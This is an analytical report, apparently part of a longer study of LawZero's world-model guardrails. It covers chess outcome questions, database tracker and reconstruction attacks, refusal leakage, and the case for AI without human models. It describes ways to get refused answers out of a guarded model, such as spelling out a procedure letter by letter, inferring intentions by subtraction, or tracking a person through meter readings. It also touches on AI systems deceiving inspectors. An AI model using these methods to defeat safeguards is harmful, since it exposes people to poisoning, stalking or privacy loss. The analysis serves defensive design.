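A short program could play chess with a world model's answers. It lists the legal moves, asks for the chance of winning after each one, and plays

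the move a with the highest Q(win | position, do(a)),

where Q is the world model's probability and do(a) sets the move. After the opponent replies, the program starts again. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, put the average number of legal moves at roughly 30, so a game of 40 moves takes about 40 × 30 = 1,200 questions. Comparing whole games would be hopeless, since two players who make 40 moves each have about 30^80, or 10^118, possible games.

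Asking what a grandmaster would play would not reduce the number of questions. A world model only gives probabilities for statements, so the user would still have to ask about each of the 30 moves.

The chance of winning depends on agents, because it depends on how both players continue. The choice test would therefore rule out "Will White win after moving the knight?", while the action test would allow it. Under the choice test, a user could instead ask whether White can win after that move whatever Black does. The answer follows from the rules of chess, so it doesn't depend on how anyone would actually play. Nobody can work out the answer for most positions, but a world model could still give a probability, as it would for an unproved theorem.

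### A network that learned the value of moves

Ruoss's team at Google DeepMind showed in 2024 that a network can answer such questions well enough to play strongly. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the values. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted value, without searching through later moves.

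In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. (A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent of the points.) The network could not have done this by memorising games, because virtually every new game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data.

The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost positions that a program would play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" to "grandmaster" because nobody has tested these networks in slow games, which would be needed to settle a claim to grandmaster strength.

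Chess also allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of question. Some networks learn to predict which move a strong program would choose, which amounts to answering an agent question about an expert. Others learn to judge how good a position is, and a player can use them to compare the positions that the legal moves lead to. The engines AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero contain networks of both kinds, and researchers have made each kind play alone. The ratings in the first two rows come from Ruoss and colleagues. The last row comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which tested a newer network for Leela.

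| Network | Plays the move it expects the expert to choose | Compares the outcomes of all legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 |
| Leela, older network | 2292 | 2418 |
| Leela-CF | 2374 | 2466 |

Asking about outcomes produced the stronger player each time. However, Leela-CF has to evaluate every legal move instead of making one prediction, which Monroe and colleagues count as 20 times as much computation.

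Ruoss and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained small networks both ways. The network that learned the value of each move solved 83.3 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, and the one that learned only Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7 per cent. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since a position provides about 30 values but only one preferred move. So the comparison doesn't show that outcome questions are inherently better, but a user who had to rely on them would lose little or nothing in chess.

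### Stronger play from more questions

Newer networks play better without search. Leela-CF was rated 2466 in the same tournament as Ruoss's largest network, which was rated 2299, and Leela-CF used about a third of the computation. Miłosz and colleagues had a related network play against itself, which raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent without reducing its playing strength.

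Programs that search are still much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. Those ratings come from a list that includes only computer programs, so they aren't comparable with the figures above. A search evaluates positions further ahead. With 30 possible moves in each position, looking at every move and every reply takes 30 × 30 = 900 evaluations, and looking one more move ahead takes 27,000, so engines skip most of the unpromising lines. Ruoss and colleagues raised the older Leela network's rating from 2418 to 2858 by adding a search of 400 simulations per move. In *CHSM8* (2026), a weaker model called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from search but took 30 times as long over each move.

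Leela's search also uses the network's predictions of which moves a strong player would consider. Stockfish's search instead works from the values of positions and assumes that each side will choose whatever is best for it. Stockfish, the strongest chess player in the world, therefore doesn't need to predict what any particular player would do. A patient user of a world model could copy its method by asking more outcome questions.

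### Predicting the moves that people make

Someone who wants to know what a beginner will play needs a different kind of model. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human players' moves. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, from about 1100 to about 1900. Stockfish's choice matched the human move 33 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on how far ahead it searched. The best version of Leela matched it 46 per cent of the time, and Maia almost 53 per cent. Monroe and colleagues report 57.1 per cent for Maia's latest successor, Maia-3, on a different set of games.

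The engines still match human moves far more often than a random guess among 30 moves, which would be right about 3 per cent of the time. People try to win, so knowing which moves win helps a good deal in predicting what they will play. Engines predict stronger players better. Stockfish at its deepest setting matched the moves of players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100.

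Facts about winning are least useful for predicting mistakes. McIlroy-Young's team defined a blunder as a move that reduces the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A forecast that people will play the best move is wrong every time somebody blunders. Maia predicted these moves better than Leela did. Bad moves are still harder for every model to predict, and *Maia-2* (2024) attributes this to people trying to avoid mistakes, which makes the ones they do make more random.

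A more sophisticated rule based on the same values would also fail. Suppose the best move gives White a 70 per cent chance of winning, and two other moves each give 40 per cent. One of these two is a tempting capture that falls into a trap, and the other moves the king for no reason. Any rule that used only the chances of winning would give both moves the same probability, but beginners will play the capture far more often.

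A user could try to fix this by asking how good each move looks to someone who thinks only one move ahead, on the theory that beginners stop there. Weakened versions of Stockfish test this theory because they search less deeply. The version that looked one move ahead matched people's moves at most 39.1 per cent of the time, the one that looked five ahead 35.4 per cent, and the one that looked fifteen ahead 41.1 per cent. The deepest version generally predicted even weak players' moves best, although it plays far better than they do.

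Maia and the engines also benefit from different information. Adding a small search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while giving it each player's previous six moves raised it by about 3. Apart from a few rules, such as the one about repeated positions, the best move doesn't depend on how the position arose. But people have plans and habits that show in their earlier moves. They also react to their opponent, and Maia-2 adjusts its predictions to both players' ratings.

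### Ideal experts and actual people

Outcome questions can replace a question about an ideal expert because the goal defines the expert. An ideal chess player is whoever picks the move with the best chance of winning, so a user who knows the chances knows the move. An actual person's choice depends on what that person notices, remembers and fears, and no list of chances contains this. The user would need records of how people behave, as Maia and Centaur do, or an answer that already includes the person's probable choice, like the expected level of the lake behind the dam. (A later section on statistical databases covers that route.)

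LawZero's example of a forbidden question, what an expert chemist would do to make LSD, is of the first kind. The user wants only the steps that work and doesn't care about the chemist's habits. He could instead propose a step, ask how likely it is to produce the result, do the same for other steps, and compare the answers. The agent rule would block the question about the chemist but not the questions about steps, so the harm threshold would have to block those.

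Outcome questions have to state the goal, so a guardrail can check that goal against a harm threshold. It can easily recognise a question like "Will this step lead to LSD?" But a user can break the goal into parts and ask only whether one ordinary substance turns into another, as a chess player might ask whether a move wins a pawn without mentioning checkmate. The guardrail would then have to infer the goal from the parts.

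The fraudster with a list of pensioners wants to know about actual people. If he asks only about outcomes that don't depend on the pensioners' choices, he can't learn which of them will pay.

### Plans with no measure of progress

Chess suits the method unusually well because the rules define every legal move, the goal is exact, and Stockfish can estimate how promising an unfinished game is. In longer and messier plans, being unable to ask what an expert would do could hurt a user much more.

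Bengio and colleagues compare achieving a difficult goal to finding a needle in a haystack, which nobody can do reliably without some signal of being close. They use the comparison to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, but it also applies to malicious users. A thief facing a six-digit lock has to try up to 1,000,000 codes, but at most 60 if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right.

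Whether a world model reveals that a single step is right depends on what the question assumes about the later steps. Suppose that only one version of the earlier procedure, with ten steps and twenty options at each, works. A novice asks whether he will succeed if he starts in a certain way. If he would guess the other nine steps, his chance is 1 in 20^9, or about one in 500 billion, after the right start and zero after a wrong one. Honest answers in the two cases would be practically the same.

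He does much better if he asks whether at least one way of continuing from a given first step would work. The answer is yes for the right first step and no for the other nineteen. He can find the whole procedure in at most 200 questions, the same maximum as if he could ask about an expert. The question mentions no agent and would have the same answer if nobody ever tried the procedure, so the agent rule gives no reason to refuse it.

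Even without a list of options, the novice could ask whether some working procedure has a written description that begins with "a", then try "b", and build up the text one letter at a time. With 26 letters and a space, a 500-character description takes at most 27 × 500 = 13,500 questions, which would be tedious for a person but easy for a program.

All this assumes that the model can answer correctly. To be confident that some continuation works, it has to find one or have a good theoretical reason to expect one. Predicting what an expert would do can be much easier, because the model's training data may include what experts did in similar cases. The agent rule should therefore hinder users most when skilled people have left a good record of their methods but nobody can judge how promising a half-finished attempt is.

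Even in chess, the values can be unreliable in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss's network, which learned from ordinary games, drops towards amateur level at Chess960. This version of chess shuffles the pieces' starting places but keeps the rules for moving them almost the same.

A user who can't get a good estimate of final success might settle for a nearer goal that is easier to judge, but pursuing that goal can make final success less likely. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network on puzzles alone, it improved more at puzzles than any other version they tested but lost about 260 rating points in actual play.

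Asking only about final success can also lead to moves that make no progress. Ruoss's network sometimes failed to finish games that it was winning easily. In one position, a move that forced checkmate in three and another that forced it in five both scored close to 100 per cent, and the network played the slower one. Doing this once is harmless, but a player who accepts any winning move can keep delaying the win until a mistake loses it. To address this, the team let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent. A user of a world model could add a deadline by asking for the chance of winning within three moves.

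Asking about outcomes sometimes yields better advice than copying an expert. Leela's policy network learned to imitate a program that searches, and Miłosz and colleagues point out that such a program's move may not be the best one for a player who can't search afterwards. Similarly, a novice who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice may not know how to continue the attack. He would learn more by asking which move gives a player of his own strength the best chance, but that question is partly about how he and his opponent will play, so the choice test would rule it out.

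People with good intentions can use the method too. A doctor who isn't allowed to ask what a leading specialist would prescribe can ask for the chance of recovery under each treatment, which is probably what she wanted to know. An engineer can ask which design will carry the load. The rule is more limiting when nobody can define success as an event that either happens or doesn't. A young barrister who asks how an experienced one would open a difficult speech wants to learn from someone's judgement, and he would learn only part of what he wants from the chance of winning the case.

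## Statistical databases that refuse some questions

Statistical offices have dealt for decades with a problem like the dam example, in which a user can infer a refused answer about the operator from permitted answers about the lake. They publish the average pay in a town but refuse to publish any one resident's pay, which a user can sometimes work out by combining enough published figures.

### A salary found by subtraction

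*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) describes an invented university college with twelve employees. Its database gives the total salary of any group a user describes, unless the group has fewer than two members or more than ten. Without the upper limit, a user could find one person's salary by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for all twelve.

Dodd is the college's only female professor of computer science. The database refuses to give the total salary for "female professors of computer science", since that is a group of one. But it gives the totals for all five women, $90,000, and for the four who are not professors of computer science, $75,000. Subtracting the second from the first shows that Dodd earns $15,000.

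This method needs a new pair of groups for each victim. Denning and colleagues showed that a single description, which they call a general tracker, can work for everyone in the database. In the college, "male" is a general tracker. The user asks for the total salary of everyone who is either male or a female professor of computer science, which is $119,000. He then asks for the total for everyone who is either not male or a female professor of computer science, which is $90,000. Between them, the two groups include Dodd twice and everybody else once. The men earn $104,000 and the women $90,000, so the total for the college is $194,000, and Dodd's salary is

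119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = $15,000.

Stricter size limits do not solve the problem. A general tracker can exist as long as the smallest permitted group is no more than a quarter of the database, and a method that uses two descriptions works up to a third. When the college's database refused all groups smaller than four or larger than eight, four permitted totals were still enough to work out that Dodd had made a political contribution of $50. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite Jan Schlörer's result that, if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible groups can be used as trackers. They conclude that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

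### Many approximate answers

A database could give slightly wrong totals instead. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, proved that small errors do not protect the records if a user can ask enough questions. Suppose a database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people, and a user may ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". If the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, the user can reconstruct nearly all the records by asking about enough random groups. The number of questions has to grow only slightly faster than n.

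The reason is that a guess that is wrong about many people will eventually conflict with the answers. Suppose a database covers 10,000 people and its answers are off by at most 5. If a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 people, its total for a random half of the population will typically differ from the true total by about 16. On some questions the mistakes will cancel out, but after 10,000 random questions, practically no list with that many mistakes will still fit all the answers. Testing every possible list would take far too long, so Dinur and Nissim gave a method that finds a good one efficiently.

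In *Research highlights*, a blog post on privacy attacks, Ted calls the theorem "simple but devastating" and notes that it later became known as the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. The theorem means that a database must either add large errors or limit the number of questions.

### The American census

The US Census Bureau tested this kind of attack on its own publications. It had released more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people in the 2010 census, and many of the statistics covered single blocks. A team led by John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct individual records of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. An outsider could confirm from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect for 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks, an attacker could infer with 95 per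 cent accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group on their block.

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that most of the matches reported in an early version of the experiment would have occurred by chance. On a block with hundreds of residents, a guess that someone there is a woman of 34 will often be right. The experiment did not compare its results with random guessing, which they likened to running a clinical trial without a control group. The objection is strong against the early match rates, but weaker for people whose race is not the most common on their block, because guessing the most common race would be wrong for all of them.

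For the 2020 census, the bureau adopted differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to published figures. Under this method, including or leaving out one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the results reveal almost nothing about whether any particular person took part. The bureau began with a low ε, raised it after data users complained about accuracy, and settled on 17.14 for the redistricting figures on people. That allows a factor in the tens of millions, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although Abowd's team found that the new system did stop the team's own attack.

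Many data users still thought the noise damaged the data too much. State totals stayed exact, but the figures for some blocks showed children living without any adults. Redistricting researchers warned that the errors would make it harder to draw districts with equal populations. Alabama sued to stop the bureau from using the method, and a federal court rejected the case in 2021.

### The dam operator again

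The subtraction that revealed the dam operator's intentions from expected lake levels also works with probabilities. Suppose that the weekend's rain is uncertain. The model gives a 34 per cent chance that the lake will be above 210 metres on Sunday. It puts the chance at 10 per cent if the gates open and 90 per cent if they stay shut. Let Y be the statement that the lake is high and A the statement that the gates open. Since the gates either open or stay shut,

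P(Y) = P(A) × P(Y|A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(Y|not A).

Solving for P(A) gives

P(A) = (P(Y) − P(Y|not A)) ÷ (P(Y|A) − P(Y|not A)) = (0.34 − 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.90) = 0.70.

The operator is therefore 70 per cent likely to open the gates. A hydrologist could probably work out the 10 and 90 per cent figures without a world model, and would then need only the model's forecast for Sunday.

The calculation depends on the model's answers being consistent. Three inconsistent figures could imply a 130 per cent chance of opening the gates. But Bengio and colleagues intend their training to remove inconsistencies between the Predictor's probabilities. The better they succeed, the more reliably a user can calculate an answer that the agent rule blocks.

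### What rounding does

If the interface rounds each probability to the nearest whole per cent, each answer can be wrong by half a percentage point. The largest possible error in the operator's probability is then

2 × rounding error ÷ gap,

where the gap is the difference between the two conditional answers, here 80 points. This gives 2 × 0.5 ÷ 80, or 0.0125, so the user learns that the operator's chance of opening the gates is between about 69 and 71 per cent. The table shows the error for other gaps, and for rounding to the nearest 10 per cent.

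| Gap between the conditional answers | Error when rounding to 1% | Error when rounding to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 points | ±1.25 points | ±12.5 points |
| 20 points | ±5 points | ±50 points |
| 2 points | ±50 points | no information |

Coarse rounding helps, but a user can recover some of the lost precision by asking about something else. With answers rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, the three questions about the lake put the chance that the operator opens the gates between 63 and 88 per cent. If the user also asks whether the river below the dam will rise above a certain mark, the rounded answers might be 70 per cent overall, 100 per cent if the gates open and 10 per cent if they stay shut. These answers put the operator's chance of opening the gates between 59 and 78 per cent. Only the range from 63 to 78 per cent fits both sets of answers, and more questions could narrow it further.

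### When the calculation fails

The table's last row shows one way that inferring the operator's intentions can fail. If the gates hardly affect what the user asks about, small errors overwhelm the gates' effect. If the gates have no effect, as with the date of an eclipse, the formula divides by zero and the user learns nothing about the operator's intentions.

The formula also fails, less obviously, because it needs answers that treat open gates as evidence, while an outcome question treats them as an intervention. Suppose heavy and light rain are equally likely, and the operator always opens the gates in heavy rain and never in light rain. The chances of a high lake are as follows.

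| | Gates open | Gates shut |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 60% | 100% |
| Light rain | 0% | 20% |

The overall chance of a high lake is half of 60 per cent plus half of 20 per cent, or 40 per cent. If someone sets the gates regardless of the rain, the chance is 30 per cent with the gates open and 60 per cent with them shut. Using these figures in the formula gives

(0.40 − 0.60) ÷ (0.30 − 0.60) = 0.67,

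but the operator's true chance of opening the gates is 0.50. An interface that answered only the interventional version of each question would therefore mislead a careless user.

A careful user can fix this by including the rain in the questions. In heavy rain, the overall chance of a high lake is 60 per cent, the same as with the gates open, so he can infer that the operator always opens them. In light rain, the overall chance is 20 per cent, the same as with the gates shut, so he can infer that she leaves them shut. The user now knows how she responds to the weather, which is more than he set out to learn. This works only if he knows what she bases her decision on. If she also listens to a private forecast or a manager, his questions will leave something out and the error may return.

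The user also has to ask more questions when an agent has more than two options. If the gates can be shut, half open or fully open, the user needs two different forecasts, such as one for the lake and one for the river, and the conditional answers for each.

### Questions about traces

A user can often avoid the subtraction by asking about a trace, meaning something that an agent's action will almost certainly leave behind. Suppose that a gauge just below the dam has a 98 per cent chance of showing fast-flowing water at noon if the gates are open, and a 1 per cent chance if they are shut. When the operator has a 70 per cent chance of opening them, the chance of a fast reading is

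0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.689.

A single answer about the gauge is therefore nearly the same as an answer about the operator.

Many traces are written documents. A user could ask whether a central bank's next press release will contain the word "raise" instead of asking whether the bank will raise interest rates, or which solvent a future report of a drug's successful synthesis will name instead of how an expert would make the drug. But writing is also an action, so a filter that applied the action test would refuse the question about the press release as well as the one about interest rates.

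Measurements are harder to exclude. The stalker who wants to know when his former partner will be at home could ask whether the electricity meter at her address will stay at its night-time level on Tuesday evening. The question doesn't mention a person, and a meter reading isn't an action. Requiring users to query in fact mode doesn't help, since LawZero's factual syntax is meant for direct measurements. A rule against predictions about identifiable people might catch this question if the filter recognised a home address, but it would be less likely to catch one about "the meter with this serial number".

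Database researchers face the same difficulty when part of a database is secret and the rest is open. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* notes that answers drawn only from the open part can still leak the secret part, because the two depend on each other. It proposes a standard, full deniability, under which answers must reveal nothing about the secret data, not even partial information. For the dam, this would mean that no answer could change what a user believes about the operator. An honest forecast of Sunday's lake level could hardly meet that standard, because the level depends so heavily on what she does.

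Researchers have found that language models, too, can reveal information that they are supposed to withhold when users ask about it indirectly.

### What a refusal reveals

An obvious defence is to track each user's questions and refuse any that would complete a calculation. Database researchers call this auditing. But the refusals themselves can leak information, as Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* shows with an example from Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and its auditor must prevent a user from learning any of them. The user asks for their sum and is told 15, then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses.

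If the largest number were 9, the auditor could have answered, because the user would not know which of the three numbers was 9. The answer would reveal a number only if the largest were 5, because three numbers that add up to 15 must all be 5 if none is larger than 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three numbers. Shmatikov compares this to Oliver North, the American officer who, on his lawyer's advice, refused to answer questions about secret arms sales to Iran. Listeners tend to draw conclusions from such a refusal.

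A refusal can also reveal secret numbers when combined with later answers. In another of Nissim's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop the user from learning any of them to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two and gets a refusal. He can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100, because only a sum near 0 or 200 would reveal them that precisely. He then learns that the second and third add up to 50. The second therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

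*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a remedy, the simulatable auditor, which decides whether to refuse by using only the questions asked so far and the answers already given. The user has the same information and could work out the decision himself, so he learns nothing new from a refusal. After revealing the sum of 15, such an auditor would always refuse to give the largest number, because the answer would be too revealing for some possible set of numbers. It would refuse even if the numbers were 2, 4 and 9, when answering would do no harm. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* extends protection against refusals that leak information to databases that answer a mix of questions about sums, maximums, minimums and deviations.

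### Refusals under the agent rule and the harm threshold

These results suggest that the agent rule has an advantage over the harm threshold. Neither LawZero nor the database researchers make this comparison, which is this report's own inference.

The agent rule can refuse a question because of its subject, without looking at the answer. "Will the operator open the gates?" gets the same refusal whether the chance is 7 or 70 per cent, so the refusal reveals nothing about her intentions. A small exception arises when the filter needs outside knowledge to classify a question. If it refuses "Will the gates be open at noon?" for one dam and answers it for another, the user learns that a person controls the first and something else, perhaps a float, controls the second.

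A harm threshold does take the answer into account. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail tests the particular probability that the Scaffold is about to release, so whether it refuses can depend on that probability. Suppose a poisoner has twenty versions of a procedure, only one of which works, and asks about each in turn. For the nineteen that fail, the model can safely answer that the chance of success is close to zero. For the one that works, the guardrail predicts that a truthful answer would lead to harm and withholds it, so the poisoner learns which version to use.

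The guardrail could take this into account, since the Predictor is supposed to predict how users will react to a refusal as well as to an answer. But that causes another problem. In the earlier toxin example, the chance of harm was 30 per cent if the Scaffold released the answer and 1 per cent if it withheld it, a rise of 3.75 in log-odds. If the poisoner can tell what a refusal means, the chance of harm after a refusal might be 25 per cent. The rise is then

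logit(0.30) − logit(0.25) = −0.85 − (−1.10) = 0.25,

which is below the illustrative limit of 1. The guardrail would release the answer because refusing had become almost as dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues also limit the total harm from the deployment, compared with a system that refuses every question. Refusals from such a system carry no information, so this comparison would count the harm that the single-answer test misses. They leave open how to apply the overall limit to decisions about single answers.

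To solve this, the guardrail could estimate how much harm would follow if the procedure worked and the user found out, and refuse whenever the estimate was too high. It would then treat all twenty versions alike, and the poisoner would learn little from its refusals. The drawback, as with simulatable auditing, is that the model would also refuse questions with harmless answers. A cleaner who asked whether mixing two products would produce a poisonous gas might get no reply, even if they were safe to mix.

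The agent rule loses its advantage if LawZero applies it only when the prediction seems dangerous. If the model refused to answer questions about a person only when it predicted that they would do something sensitive, a refusal would suggest that it had made that prediction.

### Noise

Noise protects people well when each person has only a small effect on the answer. If 10,000 farmers grow equal amounts of wheat, one farmer's decision changes the harvest by at most 0.01%. An error of 0.1% in the forecast would hide that change and still be too small to matter to the forecast's users.

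The dam operator has much more influence. Suppose the interface is meant to leave a user unsure of her probability by 20 points in either direction. If the user already knows the two conditional figures, the forecast for Sunday has to be wrong by up to 0.20 × 80 = 16 points. A true chance of 34 per cent could then appear as anything from 18 to 50 per cent, which is little use to the farmer deciding whether to move his cattle. Census noise likewise matters little for a large city but can badly distort the figures for a block.

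Noise that is newly drawn for each answer also averages out. A user who asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers reduces the typical error to a tenth. The interface can prevent this by giving the same noisy answer each time, but it has to recognise when two questions are the same. It is easy to match "Will the lake be above 210 metres?" with "Will the lake be above 21,000 centimetres?", but harder to notice that a question about whether a certain footpath will be under water is about the same level.

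LawZero could instead train the Predictor with differential privacy, so that no single record had much effect on it. That would help to hide whether the training data contained a particular person's emails. It would do little to prevent predictions about the dam operator, because differential privacy doesn't stop inferences from general facts. A good model could predict her actions from the weather forecast, the dam's rules and what operators usually do.

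### Budgets and logs

Query budgets work best against attacks that need many questions. A user who spells out a procedure one letter at a time may need more than 13,000 questions, so a limit of 100 a day would slow him down considerably. The calculation about the dam takes three questions, or one if the user knows some hydrology, and no useful service could set its limit that low.

Differential privacy allows a more precise budget. Under the simplest accounting, the values of ε for separate answers add up, so ten answers at 0.1 use a total of 1. More sophisticated accounting allows more answers, but a public website that handles a million questions would still have to make each answer very noisy or eventually stop answering. The Census Bureau can divide its budget among tables it plans in advance, but the operator of a world model can't know what users will ask next year.

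An auditor could keep a history of each user's questions and apply the agent rule to combinations of them. If it had already given a user the chance of a high lake with the gates open and the chance with them shut, it would refuse to give the overall chance. This refusal could be simulatable, since the earlier answers are enough to show that the third would reveal the operator's intentions. But the auditor has no record of what the user has learned elsewhere. A hydrologist may be able to work out the first two chances without asking, so to protect the operator the auditor would have to refuse everybody the forecast for Sunday, even as a first question.

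Users can also work out a secret from the answers because they know what values it can take. Suppose that four workers have each voted for or against a strike, and a database reveals three totals. Exactly one of Ann, Ben and Dee voted for it, exactly one of Ben and Cal did, and exactly one of Ann and Cal did. If the secrets could be any numbers, as salaries nearly can, three such totals would leave many possibilities. But each vote is either for or against, so if Cal had voted against, Ann and Ben must both have voted for the strike, which contradicts the first total. Cal therefore voted for it, Ann and Ben voted against it, and Dee voted for it. An auditor that treated the votes as ordinary numbers would have approved all three answers. Many questions about agents concern yes-or-no choices like these, such as whether someone will sign, resign or attack.

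Logs can also help after questions have been answered. Shmatikov distinguishes online auditing, which checks each question before it is answered, from offline auditing, which examines past questions for breaches. Offline auditing is easier to combine with human judgement and doesn't delay answers, but it can't undo what a user has learned. It should deter people who have given their real names and have something to lose, such as a researcher whose university has signed a contract, but it would do less to deter an anonymous member of the public with several accounts.

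Even a complete log may not show why a user asked a question. A farmer, a hydrologist and a saboteur might all ask the same three questions about the lake. An investigator could look at what else they asked, but the log would then be a detailed record of the worries and plans of everyone who used the service. LawZero would have to protect that record too.

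## Training a model without knowledge of people

Filters, noise and query logs are meant to keep users from getting predictions that a world model can make. A developer could instead try to build a model that can't make them because it never learned about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the case for such systems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI, in which a model would train only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which show what a neural network is computing, to check that it wasn't modeling anything else.

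The idea has roots in older research on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and on ways to confine them. Kumar and Garrabrant note that some of this work does not rely on modelling people. But they found that practical work on building safe AI nearly always relied on it, usually because developers used people's approval or behaviour to convey what the system should do.

### Why ignorance might make a system safer

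Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose an AI system designs mass transit networks, and inspectors test it on invented cities before trusting it with a real one. The designs look sensible and come with persuasive evidence. If the system knows nothing about people, it can hardly have tailored that evidence to the inspectors, so a design that looks good probably is good. A system that knows what impresses inspectors might pass even if its designs are bad.

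Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Say that half of the designs are good and that inspectors approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If 10 per cent of the bad designs also get through, the chance that an approved design is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

If the system understands the inspectors well enough to get 60 per cent of its bad designs approved, the chance falls to 0.60.

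Training a model without knowledge of people doesn't entirely remove the problem. If developers keep repairing a system until inspectors stop finding faults, the remaining faults may just be hard to find. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure towards hidden faults to be weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system, not throughout training. LawZero's Predictor should need the protection of not knowing about people less than most systems, since its training never rewards approval, but that protection would matter if the training failed.

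Programming errors may also do less damage in a system without knowledge of people. If a developer accidentally reverses the sign of a goal, a puzzle-solving system becomes bad at puzzles, but a system that pursues what people want may start to pursue what they least want. Other actors could also use threats to control a system that has people's welfare as a goal. Deceiving overseers would also be harder for a system without information about the mistakes they tend to make.

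People make plans, so a network that predicts people well may develop parts that plan. Kumar and Garrabrant list this among the dangers of modelling people, though they think the added risk is small. They also raise the moral concern that a detailed enough model of a person could itself suffer.

Hubinger connects the danger of hidden planning to particular questions. To answer "What is the best action for this agent to take?", a world model probably has to search for that action. A developer who wanted a pure world model would have to rule out such questions, make sure that the model estimated the answers without searching, or find another way to make the questions safe. This gives LawZero a reason other than misuse to refuse some questions about agents. But refusing them at the public interface leaves the network able to search. Leaving people out of the training data doesn't remove that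 ability either, because a model with no knowledge of people could still search for the best chess move.

In a 2021 debate about the essay, a defender of its approach argued mainly that a ban on modeling people would be easier to check by inspecting a network than a ban on manipulation. He thought that, with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell a network that is modeling physics from one that is modeling people. He saw no hope of telling whether a network was modeling people for a legitimate reason or in order to manipulate them.

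His opponent was more optimistic about inspection and thought the ban had a drawback. When people give a system feedback on how it reasons, and not only on its results, the system learns about those people. The ban would rule out such feedback, so developers would have to let the system discover its own way of reasoning, which might be strange and hard to follow. He also doubted that ignorance of people would protect anyone from a vastly more capable system. If it had goals, it would have a reason to learn about the people around it, and it might do so quickly. The defender agreed that a system without models of humans could not be a permanent solution, but he wanted more research on it because he was pessimistic about the alternatives.

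### Jobs that need knowledge of people

Designing a transit network requires some knowledge of its passengers, and even scientific data contain traces of people. Laboratories tend to study proteins that matter in human disease or are easy to work with. A model trained on their results could learn something about what people care about, though this is far from knowing how to discourage someone from voting.

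Stating a useful goal without referring to people is also hard. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit objectives usually leave out something people care about, which is one reason developers ask people for feedback instead. The problem is milder for a world model, which has no objective to pursue, but its users can still leave something they care about out of their questions. An engineer could ask which dam gate is most likely to withstand a flood. The answer might be a gate so awkward to use that operators would wedge it open, and a model ignorant of people could not warn her of this even if she thought to ask.

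Hubinger's main objection is that STEM AI could not help align other AI systems, that is, make them pursue what people intend. STEM AI's safety comes from not thinking about people, but aligning an AI system with people requires thinking about them. The technology it produced might even make matters worse by helping others build powerful AI without making that AI more likely to be safe. Hubinger suggests that STEM AI could work on technologies that might assist alignment, such as emulating a whole human brain on a computer, but doubts whether this would help.

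Hubinger's claim that such a model "can't be used to do alignment work" seems too strong, because some of that work is mathematics. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and a system that knew only mathematics could check the proof. But that system could not judge whether the designers had chosen the right harms to consider, or whether honest answers would be safe to give to real users.

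The objection is more serious for LawZero's design. The harm threshold depends on predicting what a user will do with an answer, so a model without knowledge of people could not apply it. Such a model might be able to predict whether a procedure yields a deadly toxin but not whether anyone would want to poison somebody. Training without knowledge of people would therefore protect them from manipulation but remove the main defence against giving out dangerous recipes. LawZero could add a second model that does understand people to check the answers, but it would then have to protect that model from misuse and theft.

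### Text has authors

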